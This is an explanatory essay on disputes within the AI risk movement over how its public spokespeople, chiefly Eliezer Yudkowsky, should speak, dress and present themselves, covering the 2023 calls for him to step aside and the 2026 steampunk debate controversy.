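# Objections to policing spokespeople within the AI risk movement

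## What critics ask of AI risk spokespeople and why others object

The AI risk movement is a loose set of researchers, writers, advocacy groups and funders who want to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe or human extinction. They worry mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Their central argument, as Martin Kaste (2025) reported it for the American broadcaster NPR, is that the machine learning methods behind products like ChatGPT have made it harder to "align" AI with human interests, and some safety researchers see a chance that a superhuman system would act quickly to wipe people out.

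Since 2023, people in the movement have argued about who should speak publicly about AI risk, and how. Some want calmer, better credentialed or more conventional speakers. Others object to these demands and call them policing, meaning pressure from within a movement on a speaker to change tone, dress, claims or venue, or to stop speaking in public. Those who make the demands prefer the term message discipline, meaning an agreement among allies to keep to shared claims, tone and messengers so that they do not undercut one another.

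### Who the speakers are

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known AI risk spokesperson and the one people argue about most. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen describes how Yudkowsky went from wanting to bring on superhuman AI as fast as possible, as a teenager on a 1990s mailing list, to calling for a shutdown of its development in a 2023 Time article. His organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and he wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its president, Nate Soares. Much of the quarrel over spokespeople took place on LessWrong, a forum that grew partly out of Yudkowsky's blog.

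Effective altruism is a related movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has by Justen's count directed more than $530 million to work on AI risk since 2016. Both movements worry about AI risk but disagree about much else, including whether it helps to have a safety-minded company such as Anthropic building the most advanced systems. Justen describes "open wounds and persistent online attacks" between them.

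The campaign group ControlAI briefs lawmakers, mostly in Britain, on extinction risk. PauseAI, another campaign group, organises protests calling for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. It split from its American branch in 2026.

Nobody appointed these spokespeople to represent the AI risk movement. It has no membership roll or press office, so nobody can order them to stop speaking for it. Critics instead apply pressure through blog posts, comment threads, private advice, and decisions about whom to hire or fund. Agreement on a common line is also hard to reach. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, found little cohesion among groups with a grievance against AI, and many people sceptical that these groups could ever settle on a single goal.

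### Four demands

Critics of a spokesperson often ask for several things at once, and an answer to one of them may do nothing to the others.

The mildest request is that spokespeople change their manner, for example by being more patient with interviewers, preparing notes, and not wearing an unusual hat. They can do all of this without giving up any of their beliefs.

Some critics go further and ask for different spokespeople, but they disagree about whether these should be professors with credentials and charm or people with no credentials in the field. The campaigner John Sherman, who spent decades in television and video production, asks for "an army of surrogates who are regular people" in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026.

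Critics also ask spokespeople to change what they say, by making weaker claims or smaller policy requests. They usually appeal to the Overton window, the range of positions a person can state in public at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Alfour, who started ControlAI's campaign, recalls experts telling him that extinction and binding regulation were too far outside the window for politicians to hear. Some recommended talking about "current issues" instead.

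Some evidence supports a version of this demand. Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), argue that psychological barriers make it hard for many people to act on talk of extinction. *Extinction Risk Is Not the Right First Sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on their work and on a March 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14.

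That is a large gap, and campaigners would be foolish to ignore it. But the trial tested what moves ordinary readers to act, not what is true or what persuades a legislator. The essay itself credits ControlAI with winning over more than a hundred parliamentarians by talking about extinction. Its author also asks for less than the title might suggest, wanting campaigners to open with nearer harms and get to extinction later, but not to stop working on the larger danger. People on both sides tend to confuse asking a speaker to reorder a talk with asking for silence about its main point. Talking about extinction also doesn't seem to crowd out other worries. The essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which stories of existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

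Finally, critics ask spokespeople to change their targets by not attacking named people. *Promoting Enmity and Bad Vibes Around AI Safety* (2026) argues that if a speaker keeps telling two groups that they are enemies, each comes to expect bad faith from the other. They then put less effort into finding an arrangement that suits both, which makes conflict, and with it catastrophe, more likely. The essay ranks such statements by severity, from a single remark to an unconnected colleague up to a prominent post telling one leader that another hates him. Its public example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. One commenter instead read the post as a fair warning to political leaders in general. The essay asks speakers to weigh such effects even when they sincerely believe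 what they are saying, so its request is closer to a demand about content than it first appears.

### Four objections, each with its best reply

The first objection is that policing spokespeople has a chilling effect, meaning that people stay silent about what they believe because they have seen others punished for saying it. On this view, people who believe in the danger watch what happens to those who describe it. If allies mock or drop a speaker for being frank, some of the others will keep quiet or say something milder than they think. Policing one person therefore deprives the movement of honest testimony from many others, and the public and its representatives cannot weigh a danger that nobody has described to them.

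Alfour holds a strong form of this view. He thinks most AI policy organisations avoided discussing extinction with lawmakers because they worried about seeming extreme, and that the omission is dishonest for people who privately fear it. He may be right about some of them, but the effect is hard to measure because people who stay silent out of fear look the same as people who have nothing to say. One commenter pointed out that those who work on testing AI models, or on more modest regulation, may simply disagree with him about what works. His argument applies mainly to demands about what spokespeople say, since changing what they wear doesn't hide a belief.

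Those who want discipline answer that reputation is shared. Outsiders do not sort the movement into factions, so a speaker who looks foolish damages the credibility of others, who then have standing to complain. Leicht gives the fullest account of how this happens in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He argues that only a small expert audience knows the arguments in detail, so whatever is most visible shapes what everybody else thinks "AI safety" is. He cites the damage from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and donor to effective altruist causes. This seems a good answer to the claim that a speaker's conduct is nobody else's business. Shared reputation does not entitle anyone to ask a speaker to say something false, but a speaker can turn down an interview without lying.

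However, Leicht only partly supports those who want message discipline. He opposes building a popular movement at all, partly because he doubts message discipline could hold one together. Useful policy requests keep changing as the technology changes. In his view, a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have an unworkable demand by 2025.

The empty-field objection is the argument that removing a flawed speaker does harm when no better one will replace him. It assumes that few people are both willing and able to make the case to a large audience, and that a podcast host who wanted Yudkowsky may not invite someone else in his place. On this view, critics should compare the speaker with whoever would actually appear instead, which may be no one. People used this argument when critics called on Yudkowsky to step aside after his podcast interviews in 2023.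 It applies only to demands that a speaker be replaced, because one who softens his tone can keep speaking.

AI risk has more prominent spokespeople than it once did. As Justen recounts, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in AI, endorsed a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed it too. But Alfour, who shows lawmakers that statement more than any other evidence, says that the people involved have been less explicit since, so there may still be few prominent people who will speak bluntly about the risk on camera.

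The best reply here is that a bad speaker can polarise the audience. People who have heard nobody are undecided, and a better speaker can still win them over later. People who first met the idea through someone they found insufferable may have made up their minds, and may hold the idea against the next speaker as well. *Extinction Risk Is Not the Right First Sentence* describes a party-political version, in which one party adopts AI safety as its cause and the other turns against it, as happened with climate in the United States. If opinion forms this way, having no speaker can be better than having a bad one. But the climate comparison is about parties, so it is weak evidence on whether one man's manner on a podcast repels more people than it attracts. The reply also works only if there is time to wait for somebody better, which many in the movement do not believe.

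Respectability politics means seeking a hearing by conforming to the manners and standards of those in power, and other movements argued over it long before this one. Objectors reason that those who decide what counts as serious include the companies and officials whose conduct the movement wants to change. Meeting their standards usually means speaking less plainly, and they can still find another reason not to listen. The movement can therefore end up choosing speakers for polish over being right and still not get a hearing. Alfour says that avoidance of the subject "presents itself as Professionalism", and that this is why sensible people fall for it. The argument is strongest against demands about manner and credentials, and weaker against the criticism that a claim is wrong.

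Those who want to police spokespeople reply that the audience's norms are real whether or not anyone likes them. Listeners who cannot check a technical argument go by the speaker's credentials, clothes and composure, and wearing a jacket takes little effort. The movement has had an image problem. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says that until quite recently most academics wrote off researchers focused on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compares the suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". But a suit does not remove that suspicion, since missionaries often wear suits too. Norms also differ between audiences. The professors wanted less zeal, while Sherman complains that ordinary Americans hear "strangers from a foreign land". I think it follows only that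 speakers should suit their audience, and no single respectable style suits every audience.

The remaining objection is that opponents can exploit public infighting. The movement has well-funded adversaries who look for material to use against it, and an ally's criticism of a speaker is more useful to them than anything they could write themselves because it comes from inside the movement. A public quarrel also takes up time that both parties meant to spend on AI. A public rebuke can therefore do more damage than the lapse that provoked it. This objection applies to any of the four demands, but only when the demand is made publicly, not in a private message. It also applies to speakers who attack their own allies, so on this one point the objectors agree with the people who want to change the target.

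Those who favor policing spokespeople reply that one speaker can harm the whole movement, and that some statements help opponents more than any infighting could, so only a public break will help. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said that the right response to the AI race would be to go to the country's AI labs and "burn them down". The center said that the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

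Criticizing Sherman privately would not have told the public where the center stood. Leicht's reading of research on the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members raise or lower support for its moderates, supports this point. He finds that vocal activists can help moderates as long as the public sees the two groups as clearly distinct, and the public cannot see that distinction unless someone states it. But talk of burning down laboratories is an easy case for public criticism. Anyone who wants to treat a gloomy tone or an odd hat the same way needs evidence that these do comparable harm.

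### When objecting to policing is inconsistent

People who object to policing are also telling allies how to speak, which is inconsistent under some versions of the objection. Someone who believes nobody should publicly criticise how an ally speaks breaks that rule by publicly criticising a named critic. But someone can consistently argue that allies should not use ridicule, lost jobs or lost funding to silence an honest claim, because making that argument imposes none of those penalties. A defender of free speech can criticise a censor for the same reason. The objector would be inconsistent if they also wanted the critic banned from the forum.

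*Promoting Enmity and Bad Vibes Around AI Safety* draws a similar distinction from the other side. It says that policing involves a threat of escalation, while someone who gently asks for less hostility is only "tone moderating". The distinction is useful but harder to keep to than it sounds. Forty gentle requests in a week may feel like a punishment, whatever each person intended. Because so much of the movement's money comes from one funder, a mild remark from someone with influence over funding can also feel like a threat, even if nobody made one.

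Friction is the most awkward objection to raise publicly, because an essay that criticises public quarrels tends to start one. Alfour's essay objects to the pull of respectability, and describes company safety teams, testing organisations and think tanks as products of a "Spectre" that steers people away from honesty. This is consistent with defending candour, because he wants his allies to say more and is candid about them himself. But he could not also complain about friction without contradicting himself. One sympathetic commenter thanked him for the work and then suggested that he could have been more diplomatic.

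## Calls in 2023 for Eliezer Yudkowsky to step aside

Yudkowsky had been the movement's best-known public voice for only a few weeks when people on his own forum began asking him to stop. In April 2022 he had announced that MIRI was turning to a strategy he called "Death With Dignity", because he no longer expected anyone to learn in time how to build AI safely. According to TIME (2023), he then decided to spend his time telling people not to build it at all, and began in February 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. He had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened, so he did more.

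On 29 March the same magazine ran Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). A week earlier the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too little, and wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and a record of every specialised chip sold. He wrote that states should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

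On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader commented under a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that the article had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was dismayed that a very prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers.

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) came out the next day, ran for about three hours and drew 1.8 million views on YouTube by one count. Yudkowsky also recorded nearly four hours with Dwarkesh Patel, whose show was then called The Lunar Society. A LessWrong user announced that episode in *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast* and was glad to see him on "a real media blitz tour".

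Patel first asked Yudkowsky what the article was for. Yudkowsky said he had assumed that no government would adopt such a treaty and that hardly anyone would support one. Then friends told him that people outside the tech industry were more open to the idea than he thought, so he said what he thought should happen. "There wasn't a galaxy-brained purpose behind it," he told Patel, meaning no clever scheme. His critics believed him and objected that he had written it without a strategy.

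### "Catching the Eye of Sauron"

"Catching the Eye of Sauron", a LessWrong post from April 2023, made the complaint at length. The title refers to the villain's searching gaze in *The Lord of the Rings*, which the post used as a metaphor for mass public attention. It argued that someone who writes in TIME, goes on popular podcasts and comes up at White House briefings has attracted that attention and is no longer speaking only to a select few. Like it or not, he is engaged in "memetic warfare", a fight over which ideas catch on. The post said it would make sense either to stay out of public view altogether or to run a thorough campaign, but that Yudkowsky was doing neither and was spending hours arguing with strangers on Twitter while easier and more useful things went undone.

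One charge on the author's list was that Yudkowsky had dismissed billionaires who might be open to persuasion, chiefly Elon Musk, who had recently spent $44 billion on Twitter. Commenters thought this was unfair. They argued that he had only told Musk the truth, that large sums would be hard to spend well, and that a grifter would have kept quiet about it. Several also pointed out that OpenAI was the result of the last time somebody got Musk interested in AI safety.

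The call for Yudkowsky to step aside came from the comments, not the post itself. The post's author wrote that Yudkowsky had already done more than anyone could expect of most people, and wanted to know where the other "adults in the room" were. By July the author had disowned parts of the post, though not its main dilemma.

One commenter thought Yudkowsky's approach on the podcasts was so bad that it was "doing much more harm than good". The reactions this person had heard from outside the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, all ranged from bad to actively irritated. The commenter warned that if the movement won over half the experts and annoyed the other half into digging in, AI policy would end up as gridlocked as climate policy. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky therefore had to "step aside as the public face of AGI alignment" or quickly get much better at it. (AGI, artificial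 general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a person can.) The commenter professed to love him and doubted that he could find the energy to improve, given his despair. But the commenter conceded that somebody had to do the job and that Yudkowsky was the one with the invitations, and did not know whether he could hand them to anyone else.

Others criticized his preparation. One complained that he had come to Fridman's show without notes, an outline or quotations, and that he would have seemed arrogant, anxious and out of touch to a newcomer. A similar comment gave the performance 4 out of 10 and estimated that it had used up six million hours of human attention, which is about right if two million people each watched all three hours. It also asked why he had no list of respected researchers admitting that they could not control a superintelligence, and why he hadn't paid somebody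 to write him notes.

This critic thought three other people would have prepared properly and scored 8 or better: Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety; Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and would soon make his own attack on cautious speech; and the podcaster Michaël Trazzi. The critic also suggested Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and said Yudkowsky should use whatever goodwill he had with Fridman to get one of them onto the show. An admirer of Leahy wanted a "council of charming doomers" to send to the media. Many comments were about Yudkowsky's fedora.

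Some people wanted a full written argument more than they wanted another speaker. They said listeners came away from the podcasts concerned but unconvinced, looked for such an argument, and could not find one. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered a paper he had written with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann as the closest thing that might pass ordinary peer review. One reader praised it but objected that it skipped the critical step of how an AI would get control of the factories it needed to make weapons, a gap that a better-rehearsed guest would also have faced.

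Yudkowsky's defenders thought the calls for him to step aside were ungrateful. One was surprised that so many people had upvoted an attack on the person who had contributed most to warning humanity. This defender argued that if Yudkowsky deserved blame, so did everyone else, and that the post could have discussed what people in general should do. Another commenter thought his public campaign was working, whether or not it was clumsy. A friend who had never read LessWrong was blogging about why we are all going to die, and the commenter's wife, who had no particular interest in AI, was getting TikTok videos with the same message.

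The commenter who made the most careful defence of Yudkowsky looked to Reddit for outside opinion. The top comments on the Yudkowsky interview were mostly favourable, and more so than those on Fridman's interview a few days earlier with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Listeners complained that Altman dodged technical questions, and one couldn't stand his voice. Comments on the Yudkowsky interview said that the conversation was dark, or that the listener was glad to hear a pessimist after so much cheerfulness about AI. The commenter granted that Yudkowsky comes across as pretty weird, but said he also comes across as "quite transparently genuine" in a way that other spokespeople do not.

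### How good the evidence was

Most of this evidence is poor. The critic who heard only irritation was reporting the reactions of people who happened to talk to somebody from LessWrong. The Reddit comments came from a forum for Fridman's own listeners, and the person quoting them admitted that the sampling method wasn't great. As a critic replied, Altman is also an easy comparison to win, because he has to be coy about his company's plans. The same critic cited a scathing tweet with 50,000 views, and someone replied that 50,000 is not many for a tweet. Nobody in the thread had asked any group of listeners what they believed before and after listening.

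Anecdotes about the effect of the TIME article are mixed. In comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on LessWrong, one user said that a very non-technical friend had just sent them the link, while another didn't expect a wider audience to be receptive to the message at all. A third saw an advantage in the size of the demand. Readers of the tech site Hacker News had suspected that the six-month letter was a ploy by companies losing the race, and this user thought nobody could suspect the same of someone who wanted every large data centre shut. Elsewhere on the forum, one person traced their first worries about Yudkowsky's judgement to the article, and another said that his writings had left them paralysed by fear.

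In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, an awareness-raising group, tested how seven news items, including Yudkowsky's article, affected the views of 350 Americans. Fifty people saw each item and answered the same questions before and afterwards. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that Yudkowsky's article produced the largest average rise in the estimated chance of human extinction, 11 percentage points. On other measures it was near the top but not first. For example, AI moved up the list of likely causes of extinction for 48 percent of his readers (24 people) and 52 percent of those who saw an item from The Economist (26 people).

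The companion report, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, seems more favorable to the professors. Support for a six-month pause by the labs ended highest, at 54 percent, among people who had watched Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on CNN or Gary Marcus of New York University on CNBC. But Russell and Marcus were arguing for a pause, while Yudkowsky had just told his readers that six months would not help. His article tied with Russell's interview for the largest rise in people's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause, 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. That measure is also ambiguous, because someone eager to vote against a pause would score high too.

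The test had no control group and measured people immediately after they had read or watched the item. Its online panel leans liberal and educated, and a commenter pointed out that 74 percent of the panel had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Existential Risk Observatory answered that a small sample is enough to detect a large shift. That is a fair defense of the finding that readers became more worried, but it does not justify ranking one speaker above another based on two readers. TIME itself may account for some of the effect, because people who trusted an outlet tended to change their views more.

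The study gives no sign that Yudkowsky's argument puts ordinary Americans off when they first encounter it. But it tested a magazine article, while the critics objected to three hours of him talking.

### The empty-field objection in numbers

In spring 2023, a former member of the rationalist community wrote a bitter essay in the form of an argument among several voices in one head. It was reposted on LessWrong. One voice wants Yudkowsky's friends to strong-arm him into "a nice quiet retirement". Another asks who everyone should listen to instead, and the reply is "i have no idea".

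This is the empty-field objection, and Yudkowsky had his own reasons for believing that no one could take his place. "I tried really, really hard to replace myself," he told Patel. He had written the Sequences, the essays that LessWrong grew up around, mainly as an instruction manual for the younger versions of himself that he thought must exist, but they had not turned up. He had also mentored one person for a year, without success. He said he was tired and might retire if he had four people who could each do 99 percent of what he did, but added that he probably wouldn't.

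Yudkowsky's failure to find a successor is weak evidence that nobody else could have gone on Fridman's podcast in his place. He had been looking for somebody to take over all of his work, above all the research on alignment, and the ability to do original alignment research is different from the ability to speak well on a podcast, and probably rarer. "Catching the Eye of Sauron" also says that he searched badly, and guesses that fewer than a hundred people of nearly the required ability had ever read the Sequences.

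The objection depends on how much the cause would gain or lose if the speaker stepped aside. Let S be the present speaker's value to the cause, with silence counting as zero. Let B be the value of a replacement, and p the probability that one appears. The total is S if the speaker stays and an expected pB if he leaves, so stepping aside changes the expected total by pB − S.

| Case | S | B | p | pB − S |
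|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful speaker, better replacement unlikely | 10 | 30 | 0.1 | −7 |
| Useful speaker, better replacement quite likely | 10 | 30 | 0.5 | +5 |
| Useful speaker, slightly worse replacement certain | 10 | 8 | 1 | −2 |
| Harmful speaker, better replacement unlikely | −5 | 30 | 0.1 | +8 |
| Harmful speaker, no replacement | −5 | 30 | 0 | +5 |

If S is above zero, leaving does harm when p is less than S divided by B. With S at 10 and B at 30, that means p below one in three. A better replacement raises B and so lowers this threshold, which means people who imagine a superb spokesperson should accept lower odds of getting one. If S is below zero, the objection fails, because leaving is an improvement even if nobody fills the role.

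The commenter who wanted Yudkowsky to step aside had said that he was doing more harm than good. Taken literally, that means S is below zero, so it would not matter whether anyone else took the interviews. The commenter worried about this anyway, which implies a suspicion that Yudkowsky might be better than nobody.

Marks out of ten don't help, because they leave out the score for silence. If silence scores 0, then a 4 for Yudkowsky and an 8 for Rob Miles give S = 4 and B = 8, and Yudkowsky should stay unless the chance of getting Miles is better than even. If silence scores 5, because a poor interview sets people against the idea, the same marks give S = −1 and B = 3, and Yudkowsky should leave whatever the chance of getting Miles. Two people could agree on every detail of the performance and still disagree about the score for silence.

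Yudkowsky did not rest his case on S being positive. Patel put to him the charge that he had done more than anyone to accelerate AI, since warnings about a powerful technology also advertise it. Yudkowsky did not deny that this could have happened. He said that if you try to alert a planet to a danger, some people will conclude that the dangerous thing must be powerful and run off to build it first. He still thought that speaking up was right, even if the world ended up with less time, because the alternative was to let everybody "sleepwalk into death". Anyone who agrees with that will not care much about the sign of S, but judging spokespeople by results requires an estimate of S, and nobody had a good one.

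The formula also assumes that there is room for only one spokesperson. Usually a second can emerge while the first is still active. Let q be the probability that this happens if Yudkowsky stays, and suppose that the two spokespeople's values, S and B, add together. His leaving then changes the total by (p − q)B − S. With S = 10, B = 30 and p = 0.5, the original formula showed a gain of 5 from his leaving, but if q is 0.4, his leaving lowers the total by 7. His critics can count as a benefit only those replacements who would not have emerged if he had stayed.

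Yudkowsky raised the possibility with Patel that people hadn't tried to become him because the position was taken. He doubted it, since an existing Eliezer would not have stopped him from trying. His own case is an odd test of what others would do, because he is by his own account so unusual. Interview slots on a particular show are scarcer than places in a research field, so a prominent guest there might crowd out somebody else. But the critic who wanted him to use his standing with Fridman had already found a way around this problem. Yudkowsky could recommend a guest by name and keep speaking publicly until the invitation went out, so there would always be a spokesperson. Practice would also have done some good without any gap, by raising S.

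### The fear of crying wolf

Another argument for caution concerned timing rather than Yudkowsky's manner. Patel suggested to him that calling for a halt while existing systems were not yet dangerous could look like crying wolf, and asked why he wouldn't save the public's patience for GPT-6. Yudkowsky answered that nobody was claiming the existing systems were dangerous, and that he thought the world would more likely than not survive GPT-5. But he did not trust anyone to time public support. By the time of GPT-5, companies might have built its predecessors into everything, which would make a halt harder politically and technically.

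A post on the Effective Altruism Forum developed the worry at more length a couple of months later. Its author thought that efforts to raise the alarm might have been "too successful too soon". If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, as the author thought most likely, the public would already have heard eminent scientists warn of extinction, and political leaders would have staked some of their reputations on it. By 2028, people would have seen the benefits of AI and the more ordinary harms that its other critics had warned of, and the scare of 2023 would look silly. Leaders would feel that they had already been fooled once, just as the danger was about to peak.

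The author did not conclude that anyone should have kept quiet, and accepted that the early alarm might prove necessary. The author advised people to say plainly that nobody knows when such systems will come, to avoid gloating over a public debate that could be lost again within five years, and to stop picking fights with researchers who study AI's present harms, because those researchers might end up looking right.

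One commenter replied that even if transformative AI were twenty or thirty years off, the AI of 2033 would be impressive enough that few people would think the warnings foolish. The author called this a strong counter-argument and "plausible-to-likely". Another commenter instead expected people to enjoy AI that seemed harmless and to remember the "doomers" as the ones who had tried to slow down something wonderful.

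There was some backlash. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* looks back on TIME's June 2023 cover, "THE END OF HUMANITY", and the headlines around it as doomsday coverage that reached absurd levels. But public awareness kept growing. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a survey that asked people for the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counted those who mentioned AI, robots or computers without prompting. The share had been about 7 percent in December 2022 and 12 percent in April 2023, and the Observatory's later *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* found it still rising. These surveys did not measure trust in the people issuing warnings, so the credibility worry could be right even though awareness rose.

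The forum post is a poor argument for replacing Yudkowsky because it expressed alarm at the success of the respectable speakers. It named Geoffrey Hinton, who had given a range of five to twenty years, and the scientists and chief executives who had just signed public statements. If their warnings turn out to be early, a calm manner and a professorship will not protect them. They may lose more credibility than Yudkowsky would, because more people believed them.

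### Who speaks now

AI risk had more public spokespeople in April 2023 than the LessWrong thread suggested. Russell and Marcus appeared on television that month. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's episode, the Lex Fridman Podcast released *Max Tegmark* (2023), an interview with the physicist subtitled "The Case for Halting AI Development". One LessWrong user wondered why people there gave Yudkowsky's opinion so much more weight than Russell's. Another user answered, in part, that Yudkowsky was "being loud right now".

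People with credentials in the field then began to speak out. Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released the statement on extinction that he and Bengio had endorsed, and by 2 June Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was polling American adults about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* doubts that talk of extinction can mobilise the public, but judges this statement the most successful effort of its kind at getting public and media attention. When Hinton later raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, the change itself made the news.

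All of these people came forward while Yudkowsky was still giving interviews. This suggests that q, the chance that others will speak up if he stays, was higher than his defenders or his critics thought. The order of events can't show whether he made it easier for them to speak up or they did so in spite of him.

Yudkowsky did not step aside. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research, and called honesty about its views a good default. Criticism of him on LessWrong continued, but some of it became milder. *Too Many Metaphors*, written after a four-hour debate between Yudkowsky and the scientist Stephen Wolfram, said that comparisons with European settlers in America had obscured the argument. The author withdrew the original title, "Yudkowsky does not do alignment justice", as too sensationalist. A commenter replied that these ideas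 are very hard to get across and that Yudkowsky had improved a good deal over the past year. The author then described finally getting through to a sceptical father by comparing humanity to ants in the path of a highway.

By 2026, people inside the AI companies were also giving warnings. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. A host who wants a guest to say that AI is moving dangerously fast now has many people to ask, although defending that view in a three-hour filmed interview is much harder than signing a letter.

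Few of them would say what Yudkowsky said in TIME, though. The employees asked for means of controlling the pace, and Amodei opposes a general pause. If the job is to warn that AI could be catastrophic, p is now close to 1 and the empty-field objection has lost most of its force. But the employees and Amodei are not doing the job if it is to argue for a worldwide ban.

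## Hats, credentials and respectability

Yudkowsky wore a fedora to some of his interviews, and the online stereotype of a fedora wearer is a resentful young man who thinks he is cleverer than everyone else. In the same 2023 LessWrong thread that produced the calls for a new spokesperson, one commenter made the smaller request that he swallow his pride and ditch the hat. The commenter thought preventing extinction and teaching the world that a fedora is only a hat were both worthwhile goals, but that they were unrelated and preventing extinction was "a tad bit more important".

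Another commenter objected that people shouldn't ask each other to be less than themselves, and compared the request to your mother telling you not to go out dressed like that. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky might be wearing the hat on purpose, perhaps to reclaim it as a celebration of being clever, or perhaps to countersignal, which means showing that you are secure enough to ignore a norm others have to follow. But the same commenter would have disapproved of a well-known rationalist who wore a Soviet flag on a podcast. Both commenters therefore accepted that clothes can hurt a cause, and disagreed only about how much harm this hat did.

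The critic then conceded that the stereotype was probably "a Very Online thing" and that most people wouldn't care, though it still seemed a little safer to leave the hat at home. The defender admitted a mistake as well. Yudkowsky had explained on Twitter that he wore the fedora because he liked how it looked. He also didn't think of himself as representing his followers, and he was open to suggestions for other hats.

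### The steampunk debate

Three years later the clothes were odder and the request was much bigger. Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a YouTube show about whether AI will kill everyone. On 1 May 2026 he announced that Yudkowsky would debate an anonymous Twitter user, whom he called 47F and later billed as a secret AI lab director. In *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, Shapira (2026) said the challenger had already put $10,000 in escrow for the chance. He added that this was not a cash grab, since Yudkowsky's time was worth far more. As Shapira understood it, Yudkowsky wanted a way for a stranger to prove that he really wanted a debate, and $10,000 seemed a good threshold.

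The video was out by 5 May. In it, the challenger interrupted, yelled and swore, and Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit (Victorian dress mixed with imaginary machinery) with goggles and a hat. On 8 May Oliver Kuperman posted *Please Be Serious* on LessWrong, asking Yudkowsky to stop making public appearances.

Kuperman argues that as public figures become better known and more respected, they choose more carefully whom to appear with, because they have more reputation to protect. Taking part in a farce damages that reputation, and when Yudkowsky does it, many viewers will also think less of the entire AI safety movement. A speaker with impeccable credentials and a great deal of charm might get away with this, but Yudkowsky did not finish high school and, in Kuperman's opinion, is not very charismatic, so he has little to impress a new audience with. Kuperman adds that Yudkowsky's clothes make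 matters worse for no good reason, since he has worn ordinary ones before and could easily do so again. Kuperman thanks Yudkowsky for his work and hopes he will go on writing, but concludes that each appearance hurts the cause and asks him to "please stop making public appearances".

That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Garish clothing is easy to change, so it is a reason to ask Yudkowsky to dress differently. Only the claims about his credentials and charm support asking him to stop giving interviews, because he can't change either before the next one. In the comments, Kuperman softened the request considerably, saying that Yudkowsky should stop or "at least take them more seriously" and be more careful about his image.

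The claim that reputation is shared is more convincing, and the debate is an example. Shapira said the debate would not be part of Doom Debates. It would go on his personal YouTube channel, which he said "has nothing to do with the word doom", and the announcement listed on Play Podcasts directed people to "my other channel". But Kuperman's post opens by calling it a podcast of Doom Debates. If Kuperman, a LessWrong regular, missed a distinction the host had spelled out, a casual viewer is unlikely to distinguish Yudkowsky from everyone else who worries about AI.

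The claim about credentials is weaker. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky is a famous public intellectual, founded a large AI nonprofit and wrote a well-known book about AI, each of which is far harder to achieve than a college degree. They also guessed that he is in the top tenth of the population at public speaking. Kuperman suggested a poll and a bet. The commenter was willing to bet but didn't want to run a poll, and the exchange ended there.

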